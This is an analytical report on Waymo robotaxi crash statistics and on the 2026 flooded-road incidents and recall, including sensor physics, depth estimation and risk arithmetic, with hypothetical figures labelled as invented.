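Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids both problems. Waymo's cars had 34 such front-to-rear crashes, against 57 expected for human drivers. The same split suggests that Waymo's cars were hit from behind in about 30 of them, against 28 or 29 for human drivers. That is no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often, but with so few crashes the interval runs from nearly 30% fewer to about 50% more.

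*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks more directly whether automated cars stop in odd places, which should make them stationary at impact unusually often. In rear-end crashes they were stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and the paper concludes that the data show no sign of the problem. This check works for cars that have stopped in the road, but not for cars that brake hard, because those are often still moving when they are hit. Abrupt braking might even lower the stationary share. A better test would compare how sharply Waymo's cars slowed before these crashes with how sharply human drivers slow in the same traffic. Waymo has the sensor records for its own cars.

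The front-to-rear result matters under either explanation, because these crashes are nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and without them its reduction would be 89%. The result has also been fairly stable. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 57 of these crashes against 102 expected, a 44% reduction.

### Shares of crashes and rates of crashes

Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those expected of human drivers. Waymo still has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers would, so a high share of one crash type doesn't mean a high rate.

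*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only shares of crashes, so that it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. It starts with 2,450 incidents from the SGO files and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model read the operators' accounts and assigned each crash a type from the federal scheme. To keep its results from depending on arbitrary definitions, the paper accepts a difference only if it appears under every definition of a reportable crash and of a driverless car that it tried.

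Two differences passed. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

The single-vehicle finding is more secure than the one on turns across traffic. The model caught all 59 single-vehicle crashes that could be identified from other fields in the reports, and its errors were crashes it wrongly added to the category, so correcting them strengthens the result. No such check was available for turns across traffic, so the paper counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as one, which gives an upper limit. That limit was below the human share in the main comparisons, but above it, at a ratio of 1.24 or 1.35, when the human crashes were reweighted to resemble the places where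 automated cars drive.

Several striking results did not hold up. At first, backing crashes appeared to make up 10 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. But that analysis counted a crash as serious if either vehicle was towed, and automated cars often need towing after light impacts. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When the paper counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

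A share can be turned into a rate when the overall rate is known:

$$\frac{\text{driverless rate for a type}}{\text{human rate for that type}} = \frac{\text{driverless share}}{\text{human share}} \times \frac{\text{driverless rate, all crashes}}{\text{human rate, all crashes}}$$

For the group that is almost all Waymo, the single-vehicle share ratio is 0.16 to 0.42. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes was 0.32 times the human rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.05 to 0.13, or 87% to 95% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. This estimate is approximate because the two ratios use different human data, but it fits the hub's 97%.

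Nobody can calculate the last term for a company that doesn't publish its mileage. If its cars crashed five times as often as human drivers overall, a share ratio of 0.3 would mean 50% more single-vehicle crashes per mile rather than 70% fewer.

### The same Waymo rate in different cities

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate. The rates below are per million miles, and the last column is the human rate minus Waymo's, multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

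| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human baseline | Reduction | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 128 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 49 |

Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even though its percentage reduction from the human baseline is larger there. The human baseline in San Francisco is more than three times as high, so Waymo's rate of 0.67 is a 90% reduction there but would be a 66% reduction in Phoenix. The larger percentage therefore doesn't show that Waymo drives better in San Francisco.

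It isn't clear how much of that baseline gap reflects more dangerous streets. For airbag crashes, the human rate in San Francisco is only about 1.5 times the rate in Phoenix (1.93 versus 1.32). San Francisco may have more collisions that injure pedestrians and cyclists without setting off an airbag, and its police may be more likely to record minor injuries. Waymo's results in the two cities are also closer for airbag crashes, with reductions of 84% and 77%.

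San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the injury crashes it avoided. In the other four areas combined, the reduction is 73%. The national reduction could therefore fall without Waymo's driving getting worse anywhere, because the fleet grew faster in cities like Phoenix, where human drivers have fewer injury crashes.

Waymo has its highest injury rate and smallest reduction in Los Angeles, although its cars have had no serious-injury crashes there. Its injury rate is 0.86 in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix, a somewhat larger difference than chance would usually produce. The streets in Los Angeles might be harder to drive, or people there might allege injuries more often.

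### New cities and freeways

None of these figures cover freeways or any city outside the five areas. The SGO files include Waymo crashes in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville, Washington and Philadelphia, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates there without reliable mileage. Waymo is also expanding its service, and said in October 2026 that a new version of its Ojai van would start carrying riders within weeks in three cities, including Las Vegas, and later in many others.

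Waymo argues that its record is also a reason to expect similar results in new areas, and its results in Atlanta support this. Its cars had about seven injury crashes there, against 56 expected, even though none of the miles behind its early record were driven in Atlanta. Even the low end of the confidence interval is a 74% reduction. For ordinary city crashes, the record has carried over well so far.

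An insurer has to put a number on that kind of confidence before a service starts. Jang calculated the credibility weight of each city's own record by a standard actuarial formula:

$$Z = \frac{m}{m + K}$$

$m$ is the number of miles driven in the city. $K$ is larger when rates within a city are erratic and smaller when cities really differ from one another. Jang's results imply that $K$ is about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record and the average across cities get equal weight.

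Waymo had 134 reported crashes of any severity in Phoenix in an estimated 46.6 million miles, or 2.90 per million, and the four-city average was 5.59. The weight on Phoenix's own rate is 46.6 ÷ (46.6 + 56), or about 0.455, so the estimate for Phoenix is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. In a new city with one million miles, the weight on the city's own rate would be less than 2%, so the insurer would price the city almost entirely on the experience of other places. If Waymo had no crashes there, the estimate would be 5.5 per million miles, and if it had 10, it would be 5.7.

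The weights depend on the accuracy of the mileage estimates. Jang divided Waymo's miles from June 2025 to April 2026 according to each city's share of the total through December 2025, which understates the mileage of fast-growing cities. Austin appears to have the highest crash rate in Jang's data, with 74 crashes in an estimated 7.3 million miles, or 10.15 per million. But Waymo's published totals imply that Austin added more than 10 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. If Austin's true mileage for Jang's period were twice the estimate, its rate would be about 5 per million, slightly better than average.

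Jang also tried to improve on a plain average by giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one. A model scored the similarity of cities from their road networks, population, land use, commuting and past fatal crashes. Boston scored 0.87 against San Francisco, and Denver 0.76 against Austin, where 1 means identical. Jang then hid each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crash rate from the other three. The similarity scores didn't improve the predictions over treating the cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that it would take about 12 cities to show reliably whether the scores help, so there is not yet good evidence that a city scored as similar to San Francisco will have a similar crash rate.

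Freeways are a bigger step than a new city because they change which crashes can happen. Crashes at intersections or involving pedestrians or cyclists account for 531 of the 841 injury crashes avoided, and freeways have no cross traffic and few people on foot or on bicycles. That leaves front-to-rear, lateral, single-vehicle and secondary crashes. On surface streets, Waymo had 125 injury crashes of these types against 364 expected, a 66% reduction. Even if the reduction for each type carried over to freeways, 82% would be too optimistic unless a large share of freeway crashes were single-vehicle. Higher speeds could also change the reductions, and this calculation leaves out the hazard of closed construction lanes, which Waymo's cars entered.

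The credibility formula is similarly limited, because it can carry over only the risks that produced crashes in the cities behind the average. Jang warns that the similarity score may miss dangers particular to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. The score also includes no measure of weather, so the highest score among cities where Waymo already operates, 0.91 for Austin and Phoenix, doesn't reflect how often roads flood in either city.

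## What happened when Waymo cars met flooded roads

Waymo opened a limited service in San Antonio in February 2026, covering about 60 square miles. By the end of April, floodwater had stranded one empty car there and carried another into a creek. More cars got stuck in Atlanta in May and in San Francisco in November. A car in San Antonio drove into water it had already detected, while one in San Francisco stopped in front of the water and blocked a lane that other drivers could have used.

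### San Antonio and recall 26E026

The first San Antonio car got stuck in early April near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On April 20, the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, the radio station WMMO (2026) reported. That night, another empty Waymo slowed for a flooded stretch of road but drove in anyway, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. The road had a 40 mph speed limit, according to the recall notice NHTSA published.

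According to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a reprinted San Antonio Express-News report, park police let Waymo onto the trail beside the creek, and getting the car out took most of Friday, April 24. Waymo told the newspaper that the car had "entered a flooded roadway" and also that it "was caught in the rising waters". The second phrase suggests that the water overtook the car, but the recall notice describes a car that had detected a possible hazard ahead and continued toward it. The operator needs earlier flood warnings to prevent the first kind of failure, and needs to change how the car responds to water it has detected to prevent the second.

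On the day of the flood, Waymo imposed its weather and map limits and suspended rides in San Antonio. The limits became the recall's interim remedy. Waymo's cars kept driving in the city for tests, with trained specialists aboard.

On April 24, the day the car was recovered from the creek, Waymo's internal Safety Board reviewed the incident and decided on a recall. In the recall notice, 26E026, Waymo defined the defect narrowly, as vehicles slowing but not stopping when they detected a flood on a higher-speed road, and left the field for the cause blank.

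The notice lists a submission date of May 6, but NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists May 1. Manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, so a deadline counted from April 24 fell on May 1. Waymo may have filed on time and then submitted a revised version, but the two documents don't show whether it did.

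In the same letter, dated May 11, NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Nearly seven months later, no amended report appears to be public, and Waymo has not announced a final remedy. The agency also requires eight quarterly progress reports, then three annual ones. These reports mainly count how many vehicles have received a remedy. Every car received the interim remedy on the first day, so the reports may add little information here.

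Waymo defined the recalled product as its driving systems "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", the day of the flood. By that definition, no Waymo on the road has had the defect since then. But the changes affected where and when the cars drive, and the recall notice doesn't describe any change in what a car would do if it reached deep water.

### Earlier floods, some with riders aboard

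The recall notice's chronology begins on April 20, but Waymo's cars had trouble with water before then. GovTech cites local reports that cars carrying passengers got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm in September 2025. Nobody was hurt, tow trucks removed the cars, and Waymo paused service for three days after the September storm. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo also paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area on December 25 because of a flash flood warning. So by April, Waymo knew its cars could get stuck in water and had a procedure for taking them off the road.

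Waymo may have had good reason to leave the earlier incidents out of the notice. The defect involves only water that the car has detected on faster roads, so a car that got stuck on a slow street or failed to detect the water had a different problem. But outsiders can't check this, because Waymo hasn't published what its systems detected in Phoenix or at McCullough Avenue.

### Atlanta, a month after the first limits

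On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded street and got stuck. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* describes videos of a Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo said only one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

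One of the affected riders was Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). She told WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, that the car didn't slow down as much as she expected before it hit the water, which was not especially deep. Waymo credited her for the ride and sent a human driver to take her home. WSB-TV (2026) later reported that some cars had stopped moving because they couldn't gauge the water's depth.

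Waymo said the storm had moved too fast. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect. This account is plausible, and it shows the weakness of the interim remedy, since limits on when and where cars drive can prevent a failure only if the operator learns of the danger before a car reaches it.

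Waymo (2022) had already described part of this problem when it introduced its own weather map, explaining that official weather stations are often at airports or in other places that don't reflect conditions on the streets its cars use. One Bay Area station sits on a mountaintop at 3,553 feet, above most of the clouds. A street can flood because a storm stalls over one neighborhood or a drain clogs, and an airport gauge would not show it. A broken water main can also flood a street. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to that, and Waymo did not answer.

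Some coverage misdescribed the failure. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* called it the failure of a software patch Waymo had sent out less than two weeks before, and blamed the San Antonio incident on the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water. The recall notice dates the interim remedy to April 20, describes it as a limit on operations, and gives no cause for the defect. The Atlanta car did get stuck in a flood while the limits were in force, but Waymo hasn't said whether that car detected the water or how fast the road was, so it isn't clear that the defect was the same.

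### Five or six cities

Waymo then stopped carrying passengers in several other cities. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, which carries a Bloomberg report, lists Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, plus San Antonio, where rides had been suspended since April. By May 25, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported six. The Miami Herald list shows that the sixth was Nashville, so both counts were probably right when they were published.

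| City | Rides stopped | Rides restarted |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | April 20 | Probably by the end of May |
| Atlanta | After the May 20 flood | May 27 |
| Austin | By May 21 | Probably by the end of May |
| Dallas | By May 21 | Probably by the end of May |
| Houston | By May 21 | Probably by the end of May |
| Nashville | Probably between May 21 and 25 | By June 25 at the latest |

Only the Atlanta reopening has a firm date. AJC cited a Waymo statement that service had resumed in every paused city, but WSB-TV reported that the other cities would reopen according to local conditions. InnovationMap, a Houston business site, repeated a Houston Chronicle report that the fleet there was fully active again. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Nashville on June 25 (Waymo, 2026) and in Houston on August 20.

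Waymo reopened the cities without a final remedy. It called the pauses precautions and said its cars can drive in heavy rain, but that it may stop service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible. In a statement in the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026), Waymo also said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur and working on more software safeguards.

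Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He thought Waymo would need more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving with humans supervising or at the wheel. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the Atlanta reopening premature and wanted companies to demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before they carry passengers. Injury lawyers have a commercial interest in such disputes, but her request is reasonable. Waymo has not published a flood test that would satisfy it.

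### San Francisco in November

Waymo tracked the storm that approached the Bay Area on November 18 and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Cars still got stuck that morning, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manhole covers and had flooded two lanes of Oak Street, beside the Golden Gate Park Panhandle. A Waymo stopped in front of the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes, and a bystander who filmed it said its lane was the shallowest. Another Waymo was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

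Around the same time, a rider named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. He said the car had pulled over more than 10 times as it met flooded streets, and that he could no longer reach customer support. Frazer guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, the storm also overloaded Waymo's support staff. One downpour can confuse many cars at the same time, so a fleet that rarely needs human help on a normal day can still run short of staff in a flood.

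The water was about three feet deep in part of the Mission District. The flooding trapped human drivers too, and firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars elsewhere in the city.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23. It cited official safety advice, unusually high tides and forecasts of severe rain, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the pause had no end date.

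### How much water moves a car

The National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars and that two feet can carry away SUVs and trucks. Six inches reaches the underside of many cars and can stall the engine or make the driver lose control.

These depths are surprisingly small because water lifts a car with a force equal to the weight of the water the car displaces. A car weighing $m$, whose underside is at height $c$ above the road and has an area $A$, presses on the road in water of depth $d$ with a force of roughly

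$$N = g\,[\,m - \rho A (d - c)\,]$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Meanwhile, a current of speed $v$ pushes on the side of a car of length $\ell$ with a force of about

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C\, \ell\, (d - c)\, v^2$$

where $C$ is a drag coefficient. The car slides when $F$ exceeds $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction between the tires and the road. As the water gets deeper, the push grows and the grip shrinks.

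The table applies this to a car about the size and weight of Waymo's Jaguars. The assumed values are a mass of 2,200 kg, a length of 4.7 meters, an underside of 7.1 square meters that sits 17 cm above the road, a drag coefficient of 1.2 and a friction coefficient of 0.3. The friction coefficient is low because floods leave silt and debris on the road.

| Depth | Share of the car's weight still on its tires | Current that would push it sideways |
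|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 100% | Water doesn't reach the body |
| 12 inches | 56% | About 7 mph |
| 16 inches | 23% | About 3 mph |
| 19 inches | Almost none | Almost any |

At a foot deep, the car would stay put in a current at jogging speed, but at 16 inches, water at walking pace would move it. A 1,200 kg hatchback with a smaller, lower body would float at about 14 inches. The model is crude because it treats the body as watertight and ignores the wheels. Real cars leak, and the water inside adds weight that can settle them back onto the road. That may be why the car in Atlanta stayed where it was in still water up to its headlights, while the one in San Antonio ended up in a creek.

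Most gasoline cars stall when water enters the engine's air intake. Waymo's cars are electric and have no intake, which removes one common cause of breakdown but doesn't give them more grip. An electric car might even be able to drive into deeper water before anything stops it.

A few inches of water can make the difference between a safe crossing and a lost car, and the current matters as much as the depth. On a flooded road, a driving system has to detect the water, estimate its depth and speed, and choose a response. It can fail at any of these steps.

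### Detecting the water

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. Dry asphalt is rough, so it scatters a laser pulse in all directions and some of the light returns to the sensor. Still water reflects most of the pulse forward, away from the sensor, leaving a hole in the lidar's picture of the road. Some pulses bounce off the water, hit a wall or another car and return along the same path, producing a false object that seems to lie below the road. Muddy or rain-roughened water scatters more light back to the sensor and can look like a flat road surface.

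The low viewing angle makes this worse. A sensor seven feet above the ground views water 180 feet ahead at an angle of about two degrees, where smooth water reflects nearly 80% of the light that reaches it. Ten feet ahead, the angle is about 35 degrees and the water reflects about 4%. So the sensor can't see below the surface until the car is almost in the water.

Cameras have the same difficulty, since distant water mostly reflects the sky. But they also pick up indirect signs of water, such as lane markings that disappear, ripples around a pole, or spray from another car. These signs are harder to see at night, and the San Antonio car reached the flood at night.

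Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and spray much better than light does. Flat water tends to reflect these waves away from the car, and at the frequencies cars use, they penetrate water by at most about a millimeter. Radar can therefore detect a vehicle stalled in a flood but not the road under the water.

Detection is still possible. Waymo says it worked in San Antonio, and a system can combine weak signs from several sensors to judge fairly reliably that a road is wet or flooded.

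### Estimating the depth

A puddle and a washed-out creek crossing can look alike from the surface. Most car lidars use near-infrared light, which water absorbs far more strongly than the green laser light surveyors use to measure shallow riverbeds from aircraft. Green light penetrates clear water, but floodwater is usually full of mud that blocks both kinds of light. Some off-road vehicles measure depth with ultrasonic sensors in their mirrors, but only once they are in the water.

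A system can instead estimate depth from objects standing in the water. If the flood covers a curb that is normally six inches high, the water there is at least six inches deep. How far the water reaches up a parked car's wheels also indicates its depth. Traffic ahead is a less reliable guide because a pickup truck can cross water that would float a small car.

Detailed maps offer another method. If a map records the height of the road at every point, and the sensors locate the water's edge, the depth of a still pool is

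$$\text{depth} = \text{height of the road at the water's edge} - \text{height of the road at the lowest point}$$

For example, if the road is 100 feet above sea level at the water's edge and dips to 98.5 feet, the deepest water is 18 inches. By the model above, a Jaguar there would be within an inch of floating. But on a 2% slope, misplacing the water's edge by 10 feet changes the depth estimate by more than two inches.

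The method also assumes that the water's surface is level and the road is intact. Fast-moving water has a sloped surface, and it can wash away pavement that the map recorded. The Miami Herald notes that seemingly shallow water can hide stalled vehicles, missing pavement and strong currents. A map is more dependable for marking flood-prone places, such as roads that dip through a creek bed, so that cars avoid them in heavy rain. Waymo's map changes after San Antonio seem to have done this, but the company hasn't listed the roads it excluded or published how, or how well, its cars estimate depth.

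### Choosing between stopping and driving on

Stopping on a faster road carries its own risk. A car that brakes moderately (at 0.3 times the force of gravity) needs about 180 feet to stop from 40 mph, compared with 70 feet from 25 mph, so it must respond while the water is still far away and hard to judge. A driver following at 40 mph who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a wet road needs about 195 feet, and may not see a stationary car in heavy rain. Front-to-rear crashes already account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

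A simplified calculation shows how a system could come to slow down without stopping. Let $p$ be the probability that the water ahead is impassable, $H$ the harm of driving into impassable water, and $S$ the harm of stopping for water the car could have crossed. Stopping is better when

$$p > \frac{S}{S + H}$$

Suppose that on a 25 mph street, driving into deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily. The car should then stop if the probability of deep water is above about 2%. If an unnecessary stop is five times as harmful on a 40 mph road because of the traffic behind, the threshold rises to about 9%.

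Suppose that one wet patch in 1,000 is impassable, and that the system flags 95% of impassable patches and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 patches, it would flag 95 impassable ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4.5% of flagged patches would be impassable. This system would stop on the slower street and keep going, perhaps more slowly, on the faster road.

This matches the pattern in the recall notice, but the numbers in this example are invented, and Waymo has not said that its system weighs risks this way. The example shows only that sensible-looking estimates could lead a car to drive into a flood, even if nobody wrote a rule allowing it.

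Such reasoning can go wrong if the car commits to a decision too early. As the car slows, stopping becomes less dangerous, partly because the driver behind has usually started to slow too. The car also gets a better view of the water. A system that kept updating its estimates of the risks of stopping and of driving on would be more likely to stop as it approached, whereas one that settled on "slow down" from a distance might carry on into the water. The calculation also leaves out better options, such as pulling onto the shoulder or taking an earlier turn.

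What is public about the main incidents covers only some of the steps.

| Incident | Did the car detect the water? | Did it judge the water dangerous? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, April 20 | Yes | Yes, as a possibility | Slowed and drove in |
| Atlanta, stranded empty car | Not public | Not public | Drove in and got stuck |
| Atlanta, Knudsen's ride | Not public | Not public | Drove into the water and got stuck three times |
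| San Francisco, Oak Street | Apparently | Apparently | Stopped in a lane and blocked it |

San Antonio is the clearest case because Waymo itself said the car detected the water but failed to respond properly. But Waymo hasn't disclosed how deep the system estimated the water to be, how far away the car was when it detected the water, how much it slowed, or whether remote assistance staff had any part in the decision. Those details would show whether the system estimated the depth poorly, used a threshold set too high for faster roads, or didn't revise its response as the car got closer.

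A rule to stop for any suspected deep water would probably have saved the San Antonio car, but it would also leave more cars stopped in traffic, as happened on Oak Street, unless they became better at estimating depth or getting out of the way. Waymo has promised software that improves how its cars handle flooded roads, but it hasn't said which of these abilities will change.

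## Why a flood failure barely changes the average

How much a hazard adds to a crash rate depends on the encounter rate (how often the cars meet it), the failure rate per encounter (how often they then respond wrongly), and the chance that a wrong response hurts someone. Multiplying the three gives the harm per mile:

$$\frac{\text{injuries}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{encounter}} \times \frac{\text{injuries}}{\text{failure}}$$

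A fleet's injury rate is the sum of this product over every hazard it meets. Impassable water is so rare that a car could handle it badly almost every time without much effect on the total.

Suppose a Waymo meets an impassable flooded road once every 2 million miles, drives into the water half the time, and seriously injures someone in one of every 100 such failures. These rates are invented, because nobody outside Waymo knows the real ones. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars would meet about 136 such roads, drive into the water about 68 times, and cause about 0.7 serious-injury crashes. Waymo's count of serious crashes would rise from 3 to 3.7, compared with 58 expected of human drivers, and the reduction would fall from 94.8% to 93.7%. If one in 10 failures caused a serious injury, there would be 6.8 extra crashes and the reduction would be 83%.

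The table varies both assumptions and keeps the 136 encounters.

| Chance that a failure seriously injures someone | Cars drive in 10% of the time | 50% of the time | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 92.5% | 83.1% | 71.4% |

In the middle row, a fleet that drove into every flood it met would still have 92.5% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet that stopped nine times out of ten would have 94.6% fewer. The interval around Waymo's actual figure is 85% to 99% from chance alone, so the published statistic isn't precise enough to distinguish these two fleets.

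The invented numbers probably overstate how many cars end up in the water, because 68 is far more than news reports have described in the five areas that Waymo counts. They may also understate injuries. The car that went into the creek in San Antonio and the one that needed recovery in Atlanta were both empty, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the chance of injury depends mostly on whether someone is aboard, it would roughly double in a fleet that always carried passengers.

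The same arithmetic shows how common a failure must be to change the average noticeably. To lower the serious-injury reduction by 10 percentage points, a hazard would have to add about six serious cases over the whole record, or one every 47 million miles. Additional minor injuries have even less effect. If one in 10 of the 68 flooded cars in the example had left someone with a minor injury, the reduction in all injury crashes would have fallen from 82.1% to 81.5%.

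Floods are also concentrated in a few hours of bad weather. Suppose all 136 encounters happened in storms that covered half a percent of the fleet's miles, about 1.4 million. The 0.7 serious cases would then be a rate of 0.5 per million miles, more than twice the human baseline of 0.21. A passenger who rode only in those storms would face a risk that the fleet's average of 0.01 doesn't begin to describe. (Human drivers are in more danger in storms too, so this doesn't show that they would do better.)

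### What a stranded car adds to the count

The San Antonio incident is missing from Waymo's comparison because the city is outside the five areas it covers and nobody was hurt. Even if San Antonio had been included and the flood had seriously injured a passenger, the reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

Waymo leaves out San Antonio because it has driven too little there for a comparison, not to hide bad results. It excludes such cities' miles along with their crashes. When it excluded Atlanta and Mountain View, California, in September 2025, Atlanta had no reported crashes, so including Atlanta would have made Waymo look slightly better.

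Location doesn't explain the other cases, though. SFist (2026) reports that people filmed Waymos stalling in Austin after the cars drove onto flooded streets, and Austin is one of the five areas. So is Atlanta, where the May flood fell within the period the current figures cover. These incidents aren't counted because the headline outcomes require an injury or an airbag deployment, but the rates still include the miles those cars drove before reaching the water.

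A stalled car may not belong in the federal crash data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* makes a crash involving an automated driving system reportable if it involves "certain property damage", an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needs towing, among other criteria. Tow trucks removed some of Waymo's flooded cars, but towing matters only if there was a crash, and a car that stops in standing water may not have hit anything. The car in the creek is more likely to qualify as having crashed than the one that stalled on an Atlanta street.

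The human data have a similar gap. The standard that American police agencies use to classify crashes generally excludes harm that a flood causes directly, so the human baseline in Waymo's comparison probably misses some drownings in cars.

### How people do on flooded roads

Floods kill people in cars every year, but these deaths are a small fraction of all road deaths. PBS reports that floods killed an average of 127 people a year in the United States over 30 years, and that flash floods killed 145 in 2024. An older average from NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, is 88 a year. Both sources say nearly half of flood deaths involve vehicles. The hydrologist Hatim Sharif found a larger share, nearly 58% since 1959, in a study described by Carrier Management (2025).

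Together, these figures suggest between 44 and 74 flood deaths in vehicles a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there is one such death every 43 to 73 billion miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers would have had about 0.005 flood deaths, compared with about 3.3 road deaths of all kinds.

By that standard, the invented fleet's 0.7 serious cases is a terrible record. Even if floods seriously injure 10 people in cars for every one they kill, the fleet would be about 10 times as dangerous in floods as human drivers, and its operator could still truthfully advertise 93.7% fewer serious crashes. The comparison is rough because the national figure averages dry places with flood-prone ones. Texas alone has more than 3,000 places where a road crosses a stream without a bridge or culvert, and a taxi fleet in San Antonio would encounter more flooded roads than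 the average American driver.

Deaths per mile combine the encounter rate, the failure rate and the chance of dying, so they can't show how often a person who reaches a flooded road drives into it. Surveys come a little closer to measuring this. In *The Flood-Related Behaviour of River Users in Australia*, 35.7% of 676 people said they had driven through floodwater. If all 676 had driven 200,000 miles each (another invented number), they would have entered floodwater at least once every 560,000 miles on average, about seven times as often as the cars in the example. But the survey asked about floodwater in general, some of which was surely shallow, and people who spend time on rivers may not be typical drivers.

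*Why take the risk?* asked people what they would do on reaching floodwater. Two thirds (66.8%) intended to stop and assess it before deciding, and 21% of that group, or about 14% of everyone asked, intended to drive through anyway. These are intentions, and people may behave differently with someone waiting at home and a line of cars behind them. Driving through is also not always a mistake, for example when a driver stops, sees four inches of still water over a road she knows and crosses slowly.

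No one seems to have published how often human drivers who come to impassable water drive into it, so we can't say whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than people in floods. But the evidence suggests that a sensible person might also have driven into the San Antonio flood. Sharif found that 86% of people killed by floods since 1959 had driven or walked into the water, and said that drivers underestimate its depth and speed, especially at night.

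### One program in thousands of cars

Waymos with the same software are much more alike than human drivers, who differ in eyesight, patience, experience and what they think their cars can do. So when 20 people reach the same flooded street, some turn around and some drive in.

Suppose each of the 20 cars has a 50% chance of driving into the water. If their decisions are independent, about 10 will drive in, usually between 6 and 14, and the chance that all 20 do is about one in a million. If the cars all see the same thing and respond identically, there is a 50% chance that all 20 drive in and a 50% chance that none do. The long-run average is 10 in both cases. Real cars would fall somewhere between these two cases, since they approach from different directions at different times and the water keeps rising.

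San Francisco's storm of November 18 showed some of this pattern, though the cars' shared response was mostly to stop. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't navigate the flooded streets, and Barmann cites a report of more than one stalled Waymo on Oak Street alone. Barmann likens that morning to the Fourth of July and a blackout in December 2025, when Waymo cars also made the city's traffic worse. On freeways, several cars made the same error at closed ramps and construction zones. Human drivers also get stuck together in storms, but more because they meet the same water than because they all judge it the same way.

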